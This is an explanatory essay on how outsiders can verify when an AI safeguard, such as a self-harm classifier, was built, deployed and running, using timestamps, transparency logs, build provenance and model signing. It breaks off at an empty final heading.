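# Verifiable records of when an AI capability or safeguard was in place

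## What has to be proved, and what kinds of record exist?

Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make claims about when a capability or safeguard was in place. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, and a *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from it. For example, a company might say that a model could find software flaws by a certain month, or that a filter for dangerous requests was on when a certain person used the product. Regulators, courts and insurers may have only the company's word for such a claim. A verifiable record is evidence that an outsider can check without relying on the company's word, such as a signed file or an entry in a public list that nobody can change without being noticed.

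In a hypothetical case, a company offers a public chatbot and runs a classifier alongside it, a smaller model that scores users' messages for signs of self-harm. The company states that version 2.3 of the classifier was active for one user at 14:05 UTC on 3 March 2026. The user later came to harm, and someone outside the company now has to decide from the records whether that statement is true.

It sounds like a single claim, that the safeguard was in place. It contains, or at least suggests, five:

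1. Existence: the code of version 2.3 existed by 3 March 2026.
2. Build: the company built the release called version 2.3 from that code.
3. Running: that release was running for that user at 14:05.
4. Action: it acted on the user's request, meaning that it read the message, scored it and set off whatever step the score called for.
5. Effect: it reduced the harm.

Strictly, a safeguard is in place when it is running for the user or system in question at the relevant time, not merely written or announced. Read narrowly, the company's statement means only that the safeguard was running. A parent or a juror would probably take it to mean more. The exact minute matters too. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing AI systems in use, makes accountability depend on an organisation's ability to show that its controls function "at specific points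 in time".

### From written code to a running service

Most organisations get software to their users in four steps. Programmers check code into a version control system, an automated system builds a program from it, the organisation tests the program, and then it deploys the program to the machines that will run it. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues describe these steps in *Deploying Code*, based on their experience at Google.

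A *commit* is one saved change in a version control system, with an author, a date and an identifier. The date usually comes from the programmer's own computer, so it is weak evidence of when the programmer made the change. A *release* is the packaged program, which the company gives a version number, here 2.3. For a classifier, the package must include the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because the same code with different weights is a different classifier. *Deployment* assigns a release to an environment, such as the servers that answer users in one region. The code affects nobody until it is deployed. Spradlin and colleagues argue that a service's settings matter as much as its code. One setting might fix the score at which the classifier blocks an answer, and another might determine which users it covers.

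Two mathematical tools connect these steps. The first is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a hash function as one that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. It expects that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash or work back from a hash to an input. NIST also notes that changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Suppose the company gives an investigator the hash of version 2.3 in March and the file itself in September. The investigator computes the file's hash, and if it matches the one from March, the company had this same file in March. The company did not have to reveal its code then. The match does not show who wrote the file or whether any machine ever ran it.

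A *digital signature* also links data to a signer, who computes it from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, it gives assurance of where the data came from and that nobody has changed them, and it keeps the signer from credibly denying the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key approved exactly these data, but it doesn't show whether the data are true or when they were signed.

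### How a claim can hold while the next one fails

Suppose the version control system holds a commit of 26 February with all the code of version 2.3, and good evidence supports the date. The existence claim holds, but the engineer who made the release built it on a laptop from a copy with a half-finished change in it, so the release doesn't match the commit. Spradlin and colleagues list this accident among the threats a build process must guard against. A mismatch can also be deliberate. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from producer to user, cites the browser extension The Great Suspender, for which an attacker published a version that did not come from the source code it was supposed to come from. Even when the source is public, most software reaches people in compiled form, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, and somebody who has reviewed the source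 still has to ask whether the compiled program came from it.

A build can also be correct but not in use. The company might have built version 2.3 properly on 1 March but moved its users over a tenth at a time, so that the user at issue still had version 2.2 on 3 March. Or an engineer might have withdrawn the release at 13:50 because it was slowing the chatbot down. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes among its control tests a cryptographic check that the model version in production is the one that passed its safety evaluation. That check would catch a wholesale substitution, but it would show an auditor little about one user at 14:05 unless somebody ran it at about that time on the server that answered that user.

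Even if the release was running for the user, the classifier may not have checked the message. It might read only text when the user sent a photograph, or it might take so long that the chatbot answered without waiting. A decision to block an answer may also not be carried out. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of individual AI decisions, separates the decision, the delivery of the instruction, its execution, and the effect that somebody observed afterwards. Proof of one does not prove the next. Even a record that the instruction was sent does not show that it arrived, which takes a separate record from the receiving end.

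The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, alleges such a gap. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, while the chatbot kept engaging with him. Fortune (2025) adds that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. If these allegations are true, a log of the flags would prove that a classifier had scored the messages, but not whether the scores led to any action.

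The widest gap is between action and effect, because a classifier can run as designed and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives users signed proof that a named guardrail, here a program that checks a model's inputs and responses, ran before a particular response. The content guardrail in their experiments had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe material, so it missed nearly half. They warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Warning signs may also be spread across many messages, as OpenAI has written elsewhere,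 and a classifier that scores each message separately might give the one from 14:05 a low score.

Even a correct block might not have changed what the user did next. The effect claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the classifier, and no system records the latter. Statistics over many conversations help only a little. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. That figure measures what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to people, and an average over many users shows very little about any one of them.

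Claims about a capability can be divided in much the same way, but the capability's existence can be harder to prove. Engineers write a safeguard on purpose and know that they have it, whereas a model can acquire a capability in training before anyone thinks to test for it. Even proving that the capability existed may therefore depend on someone later testing an old copy of the model.

### Which record bears on which claim

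| Kind of record | What it is | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | Evidence, from a party or system other than the record's owner, that data existed by a certain time | Existence |
| Transparency log | An append-only public list whose operator cannot alter old entries without detection by those who monitor it | Existence, of code or of a release |
| Training records | Logs of a training run and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at points along the way | Existence, of a trained model or a capability |
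| Build provenance | A signed statement of which source, inputs and build system produced a release | Build |
| Remote attestation | A signed statement from hardware about the code loaded on a machine that the verifier cannot inspect | Running |
| Runtime log | A record that a system writes while it serves users | Action, and to some extent running |

Some of this is ordinary practice in other software. Google's Pixel phones, for instance, use transparency logs, according to transparency.dev. The table has no row for the effect claim, which needs other evidence, such as tests of the classifier's accuracy and testimony about what the user did.

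Hashes link these separate records into a chain. In the invented case, an investigator would do best to work backwards from the attestation by the server that answered the user, which contains a hash of the program loaded there. The investigator looks for build provenance that gives the same hash for its output, reads which commit went into the build, and then looks for a trusted timestamp on that commit. If the hashes don't match at any step, the records on either side may be genuine and still concern different programs. The runtime log can easily lack a link to the other records, because an entry such as "classifier 2.3, score 0.41" contains only a version name, which a company can give to any program. An entry that included the release's hash would be better evidence.

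### What a regulator, a court and an insurer need to know

A regulator cares more about whether what the company told the public was true, and for how many people, than about what happened to one user in one minute. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge as unfounded claims of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had implemented age-specific measures, including parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). To test this reply, a regulator needs the date each measure started running, the share of users who had it, and evidence that it worked.

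When an injured person or a bereaved family goes to court, the whole case may depend on what was in place at that minute. If 99% of users had version 2.3 on 3 March, the claimant's lawyer will ask whether the person harmed was in the other 1%. The court needs admissible evidence on the action claim and on what caused the harm. Even if the facts are clear, it may also have to decide whether the developer is liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from December 2026, follows families in San Francisco who are finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

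Before an insurer sells cover, it wants to know whether the safeguards described in the application are running and likely to keep running. After a loss, it wants to know whether they were running when the loss occurred. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed standard for approving high-risk AI systems, argues that insurers and regulators need a cryptographically verifiable trail of evidence instead of the vendor's assurances. Under the proposal, the approving body bases its decision on a bundle of documents, and a hash fixes the bundle's contents. The bundle would be fairly good evidence of what an insurer knew when it set the price, but it would not show what a server was running months later.

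### Forged, wrong and incomplete records

Suppose the company produces a log entry that lists version 2.3 as serving the user at 14:05. The entry can fail as evidence for the investigator in three ways, and a technique that addresses one may not address the others.

A record may be forged. Someone may have changed it later, or written it in June and dated it March. Hashes and signatures are good at exposing changes. Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attacks on their own system by altering the guardrail's code, the signed proof or the chatbot's response, and the verification step caught every one. Backdating by the key's rightful holder is harder to expose because the signature will be valid, so detecting it requires a date from somebody else.

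The entry may instead be genuine but wrong. Perhaps the server's clock was twenty minutes fast, and the entry should read 13:45, five minutes before the engineer withdrew the release. Perhaps the logging code copies the version number from a settings file without checking which program the server has loaded. Or the company may be lying in its own name. Abak points out that a producer with a valid key can issue a well-formed, correctly signed report that is false. Signing cannot fix these problems, so the investigator needs a second source that the same error or the same person could not have affected.

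The log may also be incomplete even if the entry is true. For example, a company could hand over the entry for 14:05 but leave out one from 14:04, when an engineer switched the classifier to a trial mode that scores messages without blocking any. Abak's format guards against some omissions by numbering the entries and linking each to the hash of the one before. An independent witness also signs the latest number and hash, so that a later deletion from the end of the chain can be detected. The witness cannot vouch for events that nobody recorded. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a way of keeping evidence on AI agents that write software, warns that nobody can reconstruct for a later audit what the system did not capture at the time. Abak's format reports such a gap as missing evidence, neither a pass nor a failure, which is accurate but may not be much use to a court that has to find for one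 side.

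## How can a record be shown to have existed by a certain date?

To show that the code of version 2.3 existed by 3 March 2026, an investigator needs a date that the company could not have chosen itself. A computer's owner can change most of the dates on it. For example, a file's "last modified" date comes from the computer's clock, which the owner can set. Commit dates are no harder to change. Git's *Date Formats*, part of the manual for the most widely used version control system, describes the settings for entering the author's date and the committer's date by hand. Attackers do this to make a malicious project look long established, according to MITRE's *Spoof Version Control System Commit Metadata*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods. An engineer at the invented company could likewise write the code in June and date the commit 26 February.

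Git makes changes to old history detectable if someone outside kept a copy. A commit's identifier is a hash of its files, its dates and the identifiers of the commits before it, so changing an old commit gives every later commit a new identifier. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, compared successive copies of 111 million public code repositories and found rewritten history in 1.22 million of them. Developers had altered about 1.16 million commits without changing the files, and about 865,000 of these had a new committer date. Most of these changes were probably innocent, because Git automatically enters a new committer date when a developer corrects an old commit. The researchers could detect the changes only because an independent archive, Software Heritage, had saved the earlier versions. Nobody does this for a company's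 private code, so the company has to give an outsider a record at the time, for which a hash is enough.

### A signed timestamp from an authority

The outsider can be a *time-stamping authority*, a service that signs hashes together with the time. The standard protocol comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, and usually goes by the name RFC 3161. In the invented case it would run like this:

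1. On 26 February the company packs the code and weights of version 2.3 into one file and computes the file's hash.
2. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a *nonce*, a large random number that it uses only once. The file itself stays with the company.
3. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for that function and does not examine it any further. It puts the hash and the current time into a *token* and signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
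4. The company checks the signature and makes sure that the token contains the hash and nonce it sent. The nonce rules out an old reply that somebody has replayed.

The main fields of the token might look like this:

| Field | Invented value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| policy | an identifier | Points to the rules under which the authority issued the token |
| messageImprint | SHA-256, 9f3a… | Gives the hash function and the hash |
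| serialNumber | 48213377 | Distinguishes this token from all others by the same authority |
| genTime | 20260226172005Z | Gives the time of issue, 17:20:05 UTC on 26 February |
| accuracy | 1 second | Puts the true time between 17:20:04 and 17:20:06 |
| nonce | 77204… | Repeats the number from the request |

In September the investigator receives the file and the token, checks that the file's hash matches the one in the token, and verifies the signature with the authority's public key. A certificate ties that key to the authority, and the investigator also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate. If all the checks pass, the file existed by 17:20:06 on 26 February. If two tokens each have one second in the accuracy field, they normally show which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart.

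All this depends on the authority being honest, keeping its clock accurate and protecting its key. An authority that colluded with the company could issue a token in June dated February, and the token would pass every check. EU law presumes that a timestamp from a "qualified" provider has the right date, so the burden falls on anyone who disputes it, but the provider must still be trusted.

### Timestamps that depend on one another

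Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had already looked for a way to stop even a dishonest service from issuing false dates. Their answer was to put part of each customer's certificate into the next customer's. The *n*th certificate contains

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ),

where *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ the customer's number, *y*ₙ the hash of the customer's document and *L*ₙ the link to the certificate before:

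*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁)).

*H* is a hash function. Each link contains a hash of the previous link, so it depends on every earlier link. The service signs the certificate and, after the next request, tells the customer who made it.

Suppose the company's request was number 5,000 and a hospital made request 5,001. Anyone who doubts the company's date can ask the hospital for its certificate, which should contain the company's hash. To insert a new document at position 5,000 in June, the service would have to change a certificate that the hospital has held since February. The service also cannot issue a certificate with a future date, because the link would have to contain requests that nobody has made yet. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of fake customers so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking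 it. The scheme also fails if the neighbouring customers lose their certificates, so a second version links each request to several others.

They also proposed a scheme without a central service, in which a pseudorandom generator uses the document's hash to select *k* customers who must each sign the date. If a fraction *ε* of customers is dishonest, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ hashes before one selects only accomplices. If half the customers are dishonest and 40 must sign, that is about a trillion attempts. The practical weakness is that 40 strangers have to answer promptly.

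Publication is a simpler defence against a fake chain. The company Surety has run a linked chain since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the chain's then-current hash printed in the *New York Times*. A forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries all over the world. Someone who relies on the printed hash has to trust only the hash function and the newspaper archives, not Surety, about the date. However, the printed hash gives only the day of publication, not the minute a record was added.

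### Hash trees and public logs

Following a chain one link at a time is slow if the nearest published hash is a million documents away. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a *hash tree*, which combines many hashes into one. For a list with four entries, the operator hashes each entry to get A, B, C and D, then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, the operator hashes AB and CD together to get the top hash and publishes it.

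To prove that the third entry is in the list, the operator hands over D and AB. The investigator hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the published top hash.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so an *inclusion proof* needs 20 hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take about 33.6 million bytes.

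Transparency logs use such trees to let outsiders check a growing list. The largest application is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism would work for any binary data, which could include the hashes of classifier releases.

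A log's operator also has to show that nobody has altered the old entries. Suppose the list above grows from four entries to seven. The operator combines the three new entries into one hash, EFG, then hashes it with the old top hash to get the new top hash. An investigator who kept the old top hash therefore needs only EFG as a *consistency proof*. If hashing the two together gives the new top hash, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other list sizes can need more hashes (four for growth from three entries to seven), but Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit that works out at 21 hashes for a log of 1,048,576 entries.

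An entry's position in a log is better evidence of its date than the time recorded next to it. In the first version of the log run by Sigstore, a free service for signing software, the time came from the log's internal clock and was stored outside the log's hash tree. Sigstore's *Timestamps* says that the time could therefore be changed without detection. An RFC 3161 token, which is a signed timestamp, avoids this problem, and so does a dated copy of the tree's top hash held by someone other than the log's operator.

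### How a log can have two histories

A consistency proof compares a log only with what the same person saw earlier, so it cannot reveal that two people were shown different logs. Suppose the company runs its own log and keeps two trees. Entry 500 is version 2.3 in the tree it shows the regulator and version 2.2 in the tree it shows its insurer. The company only adds entries to each tree, so the regulator and the insurer can both check consistency every day for a year and find nothing wrong. They would discover the fraud only by comparing top hashes for the same number of entries. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone provides a remedy outside their protocol.

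One remedy is to have *witnesses*, independent parties who add their own signatures to a log's top hash. A witness signs only after checking that the new top hash is consistent with the last one it signed. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but that it takes a set of witnesses to expose a log that keeps two histories. If a user accepts a top hash only when, say, eight of 15 named witnesses have signed it, at least one witness would have to sign both of two conflicting top hashes for both to be accepted. When the post appeared, the network had 15 devices, held by custodians around the world. Witnesses do not look at the entries, so they would also sign the top hash of a log full of false reports.

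Comparing top hashes may still not reveal that an entry is missing. When someone submits an entry to a Certificate Transparency log, the log returns a signed receipt promising to add it, typically within 24 hours. A dishonest operator could issue the receipt and never add the entry, and everyone would then see the same incomplete tree. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) tested the system with automated proof software. The basic version could reliably identify wrongdoers only if the log was honest. Adding comparisons between users did not remove this limit, but checking receipts against the log did. Google does this with receipts from Chrome users who have opted in. An investigator who receives only a receipt should also ask for the inclusion proof.

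These checks also take time and some organisation. *Fortress* (2026) notes that existing systems expose a split history only eventually, and that they rely on a trusted public bulletin board or a separate channel where users can compare the histories they were shown. It explores whether users could instead rely on existing contacts, such as people they already message or the vendors of their software. For a company's private release log, there may be very few such contacts. If the regulator is the only reader, the company would gain nothing from a second history, but nobody could detect one either.

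### Bitcoin as a public witness

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, built OpenTimestamps, which uses the Bitcoin ledger as the published record. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose participants keep copies of a single public ledger. They add a block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block's header contains an approximate time and the top hash of a tree of its transactions.

A user sends a hash to an OpenTimestamps server, which combines all the hashes it receives within one second into a hash tree. A second server, the *calendar*, stores the top hash and later places a hash derived from it in a Bitcoin transaction. The proof lists the hashing steps from the user's file to the block header. Stamping is free because many files share a transaction. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped 750 million of the archive's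 files this way.

Until the transaction is in a block, which can take hours, the user depends on the calendar to complete the timestamp and keep it available. After that, the user can download the complete proof and no longer needs any server. The calendar cannot forge an early date, because it cannot alter an old block. The user still has to trust the hash functions and the Bitcoin network, though rewriting a block from months ago would take enormous computing power.

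The drawback is that a block's time is only approximate. Todd judges that it is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. That would be precise enough to show that code from 26 February existed before 3 March, but not to settle whether an engineer changed a setting at 14:04 or 14:06.

### Latest and earliest dates

All of these methods give only the latest date on which the record could have been created. A file with a token from 26 February may already have been a year old by then. Haber and Stornetta describe a timestamp as evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document.

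A record can be shown to have been created no earlier than a certain date only if it depends on something nobody could have known before then, as a photograph of a hostage with that day's newspaper does. According to Bayer and colleagues, an unpredictable event fixes the earliest date, and an event that the record causes and others can observe fixes the latest. NIST's Randomness Beacon provides a convenient unpredictable event by publishing a random number every minute.

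Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used timestamps and a randomness beacon in a trial of how language models turn written theories into programs. Panossian finished the analysis plan on 4 August 2026 and timestamped it with an RFC 3161 token and three OpenTimestamps submissions. A later value of the beacon then determined how the two text formats were assigned within each of 16 pairs. A reader can check that the plan came before the random value and the assignments came after it, without taking Panossian's word.

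A random value shows that test results are recent only if the results depend on it. If the company pastes today's value at the top of a year-old test report, the file is new but the results are still a year old. The company would provide better evidence by using the value to choose 500 test messages from a bank of 100,000 and then running the classifier on those. That evidence is weaker if the company could have run the classifier on all 100,000 in advance and saved the results.

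### What the date leaves open

Like a signature, a timestamp does not show that a record is true or that anyone used it. Timestamping a runtime log does not supply missing entries. A timestamp also does not show who wrote the record, because anyone with a copy of a file can have it stamped, and RFC 3161 prohibits the timestamping authority from including the requester's identity in the token.

A company can also stamp several versions and later reveal only the convenient one, which is more troubling. Todd gives the example of someone who foresees a dispute over whether a colleague said X or Y in an online chat, and stamps two conflicting logs. The invented company could stamp all 1,024 combinations of ten two-position settings on 26 February at no cost. After the user came to harm, it could produce the version with the strictest threshold and a valid proof. An investigator could not learn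 the contents of the other 1,023 from their hashes, and might not know that those versions existed.

Cryptography can't prevent this, but procedure can make it harder. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a business put the hash of every document it creates into a daily log and have the log timestamped, which would also show whether someone had later destroyed a document. For classifier releases, a regulator could require a single public log with numbered entries and reject any release missing from it. An investigator could then ask to see every entry from February, and ask a company why it had logged 1,024 versions of the same release. The company could still leave a release out of the log, but then it would have no accepted date for that release.

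If the company stamps all its documents on the day it creates them, it does so before anyone can know which ones will be incriminating or which changes would be useful. A token the company obtained routinely, a week before the user's conversation, is therefore more convincing than one for a single file it selected.

### Stolen keys and ageing hashes

A timestamp may have become less reliable by the time of a lawsuit, which may come years after the event. Someone who steals an authority's signing key can issue tokens with any date, so under RFC 3161 nobody should then trust any token signed with that key, including genuine ones from before the theft. An audit trail of everything the authority issued, or a second token from a different authority, may help to distinguish genuine tokens from false ones. If the authority simply retires a key, its older tokens stay valid as long as the revocation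 notice gives a harmless reason. If the notice gives no reason, all tokens signed with that key become invalid.

The company's own signing key can leak too. A thief could then sign a fake version 2.3 and claim that the company made it in February. To guard against this, the company can have its signature stamped as well as the file. In the check described by Adams and colleagues, the token's time must fall within the validity period of the company's certificate and before any revocation. A signature that passes remains good after the certificate expires.

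If a hash function is broken, all the timestamps that have already used it come into question, as Haber and Stornetta observed in 1991. RFC 3161 uses MD5 and SHA-1 to illustrate the length of a hash, and researchers have since found *collisions* for both, meaning pairs of different files with the same hash. Git has traditionally computed commit identifiers with SHA-1, so it would be safer to timestamp a SHA-256 hash of the files than the commit identifier alone.

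A timestamp has to be renewed before the method behind it fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed stamping the old certificate again with a newer method. A year later, with Bayer, they corrected this, because the certificate contains only the old hash. If someone later learns to produce a second file with that hash, the renewed certificate fits both files. The new timestamp therefore has to cover the document and the old certificate together. It then shows that this exact document had this certificate at a time when nobody could yet forge one. The company, or an archive acting for it, has to remember to renew the timestamp every time, and a lapse is hard to repair afterwards.

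### What the token adds on 3 March

With the token from 26 February, the investigator does not need to rely on the commit date. If the hash matches and the authority is honest, the code of version 2.3 existed five days before the conversation, so nobody wrote it in June to fit the lawsuit. This establishes the existence claim but not the other four. An OpenTimestamps proof for the same file would make the date more secure, because a corrupt authority could not have forged it.

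The investigator should also check what the company hashed. Developers often keep a model's weights outside the version control system because the files are large. A token for the commit covers the weights only if the commit contains their hash, and it does not cover a blocking threshold in a separate settings file. If the earliest token dated from 4 March, the company would have no proof of this kind for the day before and would have to find other evidence, but its statement would not be refuted.

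## What does signed build provenance prove about a release?

The timestamp from 26 February shows that the code and weights of version 2.3 existed by then, but users get a release that the company's build system made from them. Build provenance is a signed record of that build, and it links the release to the code and weights.

Suppose an engineer orders the build on 1 March. The company's build platform, an automated service, fetches the commit and the weights, runs the build steps and packs the result into one file. Then it writes and signs a statement of what it did.

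### Inside a provenance statement

The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for verifiable claims about the steps of producing software. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement four fields: the format version; the *subject*, which lists the files concerned with their hashes; the *predicate type*, which identifies the kind of claim; and the *predicate*, which contains the claim itself. Software matches a statement to a file purely by hash, and the file's name is optional. If someone renamed the old release "2.3", the provenance for version 2.3 would not match it.

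SLSA defines a predicate for builds. For the invented release, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Invented value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| subject | classifier-2.3, SHA-256 c41d… | Identifies the finished release |
| buildType | an identifier | Points to a description of this kind of build |
| externalParameters | repository address, tag v2.3 | Records what the engineer asked for |
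| resolvedDependencies | commit 5e0b…, weights file 7a92… | Lists what the platform fetched |
| builder.id | the company's build platform | Identifies whom the reader has to trust |
| startedOn, finishedOn | 09:12:40 and 09:31:05 UTC, 1 March 2026 | Give the time of the build |

An investigator hashes the release file, looks for that hash in the provenance's subject field and checks the signature. The signer must also be allowed to sign for the builder named in the provenance. For example, Google can sign for Google's build service, but GitHub cannot.

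The investigator then compares the external parameters with a list of expected values, because genuine provenance can describe the wrong build. If the engineer had typed the name of an experimental branch, the platform would have recorded that name and signed the statement. A list that the company drew up after the lawsuit began would be weak evidence of what the values should have been.

Some provenance fields are weaker evidence than they appear. Even at SLSA's highest build level, the list of dependencies is only "best effort", so a build script could download the model weights without them being listed. The build's start and finish times are optional, and the build platform supplies them. An outsider who doubts the platform's clock also needs a trusted timestamp on the provenance.

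### What each SLSA level protects against

SLSA version 1.2 grades builds and source code on separate tracks. SLSA sets out the build levels, and SLSA's *Source* the source levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | None | None |
| Build 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from a commit that is not in the official repository, but is trivial to forge |
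| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Exposes changes made to the release after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder, including by insiders |
| Source 1 | The organisation uses version control | Identifies exact revisions, with little protection against tampering |
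| Source 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each new revision | Guards against rewritten history |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules | Guards against changes that bypass those rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Guards against a malicious change by one insider |

SLSA Source Level 2 helps with the unreliable commit dates because the hosting platform must record when each change joined the branch. The record starts only when the company adopts the Source track, and SLSA's guarantees don't cover earlier revisions. A company may also remove material for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public record. It must document how it handles such removals and should log them, so an investigator should ask for that log.

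The build levels assume that the platform's administrators are honest. That is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers, but much less so for a court that doubts the company itself. SLSA acknowledges that it has no solution for closed-source software from a malicious producer. If the invented company runs its own Level 3 platform, an ordinary engineer would find it very hard to forge the provenance, but an administrator might not. Provenance from an independent build service would be better evidence.

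### Who signed it?

A signature is useful only if the investigator knows whose key made it, and long-lived keys can leak. Sigstore replaces them with single-use keys. Sigstore's *Overview* explains that the signing program creates a key pair and sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with a token from an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, confirming the signer's identity. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes. The program signs the release, discards the private key and records the release's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log.

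The identity can be a person's email address or a particular automated workflow. For version 2.3, the workflow would be more informative because it would tie the signature to the company's release process rather than just to an employee.

By September the certificate will have long expired, so the investigator needs evidence that the signing took place within the 10 minutes it was valid. Since Rekor's second version, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced in 2025, a separate timestamp authority has supplied that evidence.

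Someone who takes over an engineer's account can still get a valid certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* relies on the public logs to expose this, and warns that misbehaviour might go unnoticed if no third party monitors them. Fulcio does not monitor the logs, so the company has to watch for certificates issued in its own name.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, worked with Sigstore on a tool that signs the whole set. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its format. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the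 model files unchanged.

A recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if even one weight, or a blocking threshold in the configuration file, has changed.

The best time to sign a model is at the end of training. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It also recommends signing the model again when it is published.

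A valid signature shows a model's origin and integrity, but a classifier that misses every message about self-harm can have one. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The producer can also sign a statement that the model reached a certain score on a test, but the signature does not show that the score is correct. Signing a model does not imply that its producer is "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", although CoSAI claims this. A signature might even help a claimant prove which faulty model the company released.

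*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an independent party also cannot detect tampering by retraining a model and comparing hashes, and that SLSA and in-toto do not close this gap.

The signed model may not be the file the company runs. Operators often *quantize* a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, which changes the file's hash. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in one quantized format on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By their most generous count, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, which an outsider needs to reproduce the quantized file reliably.

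Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and matched one exactly using the published descriptions. After they added a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one common type of processor. Ordinary builds on two types of processor could also turn the same weights into different files, so a mismatch may come from the compiler and not from tampering. If the invented company quantizes its classifier, it should also sign the quantized file and keep provenance for the conversion.

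### How many developers sign their models?

NVIDIA is the clearest example of model signing. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in the NGC Catalog since March 2025 has been signed, although Sigstore dates the adoption to July. OpenSSF also reports work with Kaggle, Google's model hub, including a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Signing on upload is convenient, but it cannot show that the uploaded model is the one that training produced.

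Hugging Face has let developers sign models with their own keys for years. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that few did so, probably because managing the keys was a chore. A current figure for the share of signed models on the site is hard to find, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined whether its 1.92 million models came with basic information about their origins. Only 7.1% declared a training dataset, and 29.6% named the model they were built from. These labels are unsigned, so they may be wrong.

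Ordinary software is further ahead than AI in adopting signed build provenance. According to Sigstore, three large package distributors (Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central) adopted its signed attestations between May 2024 and January 2025.

### Refusing a release that lacks evidence

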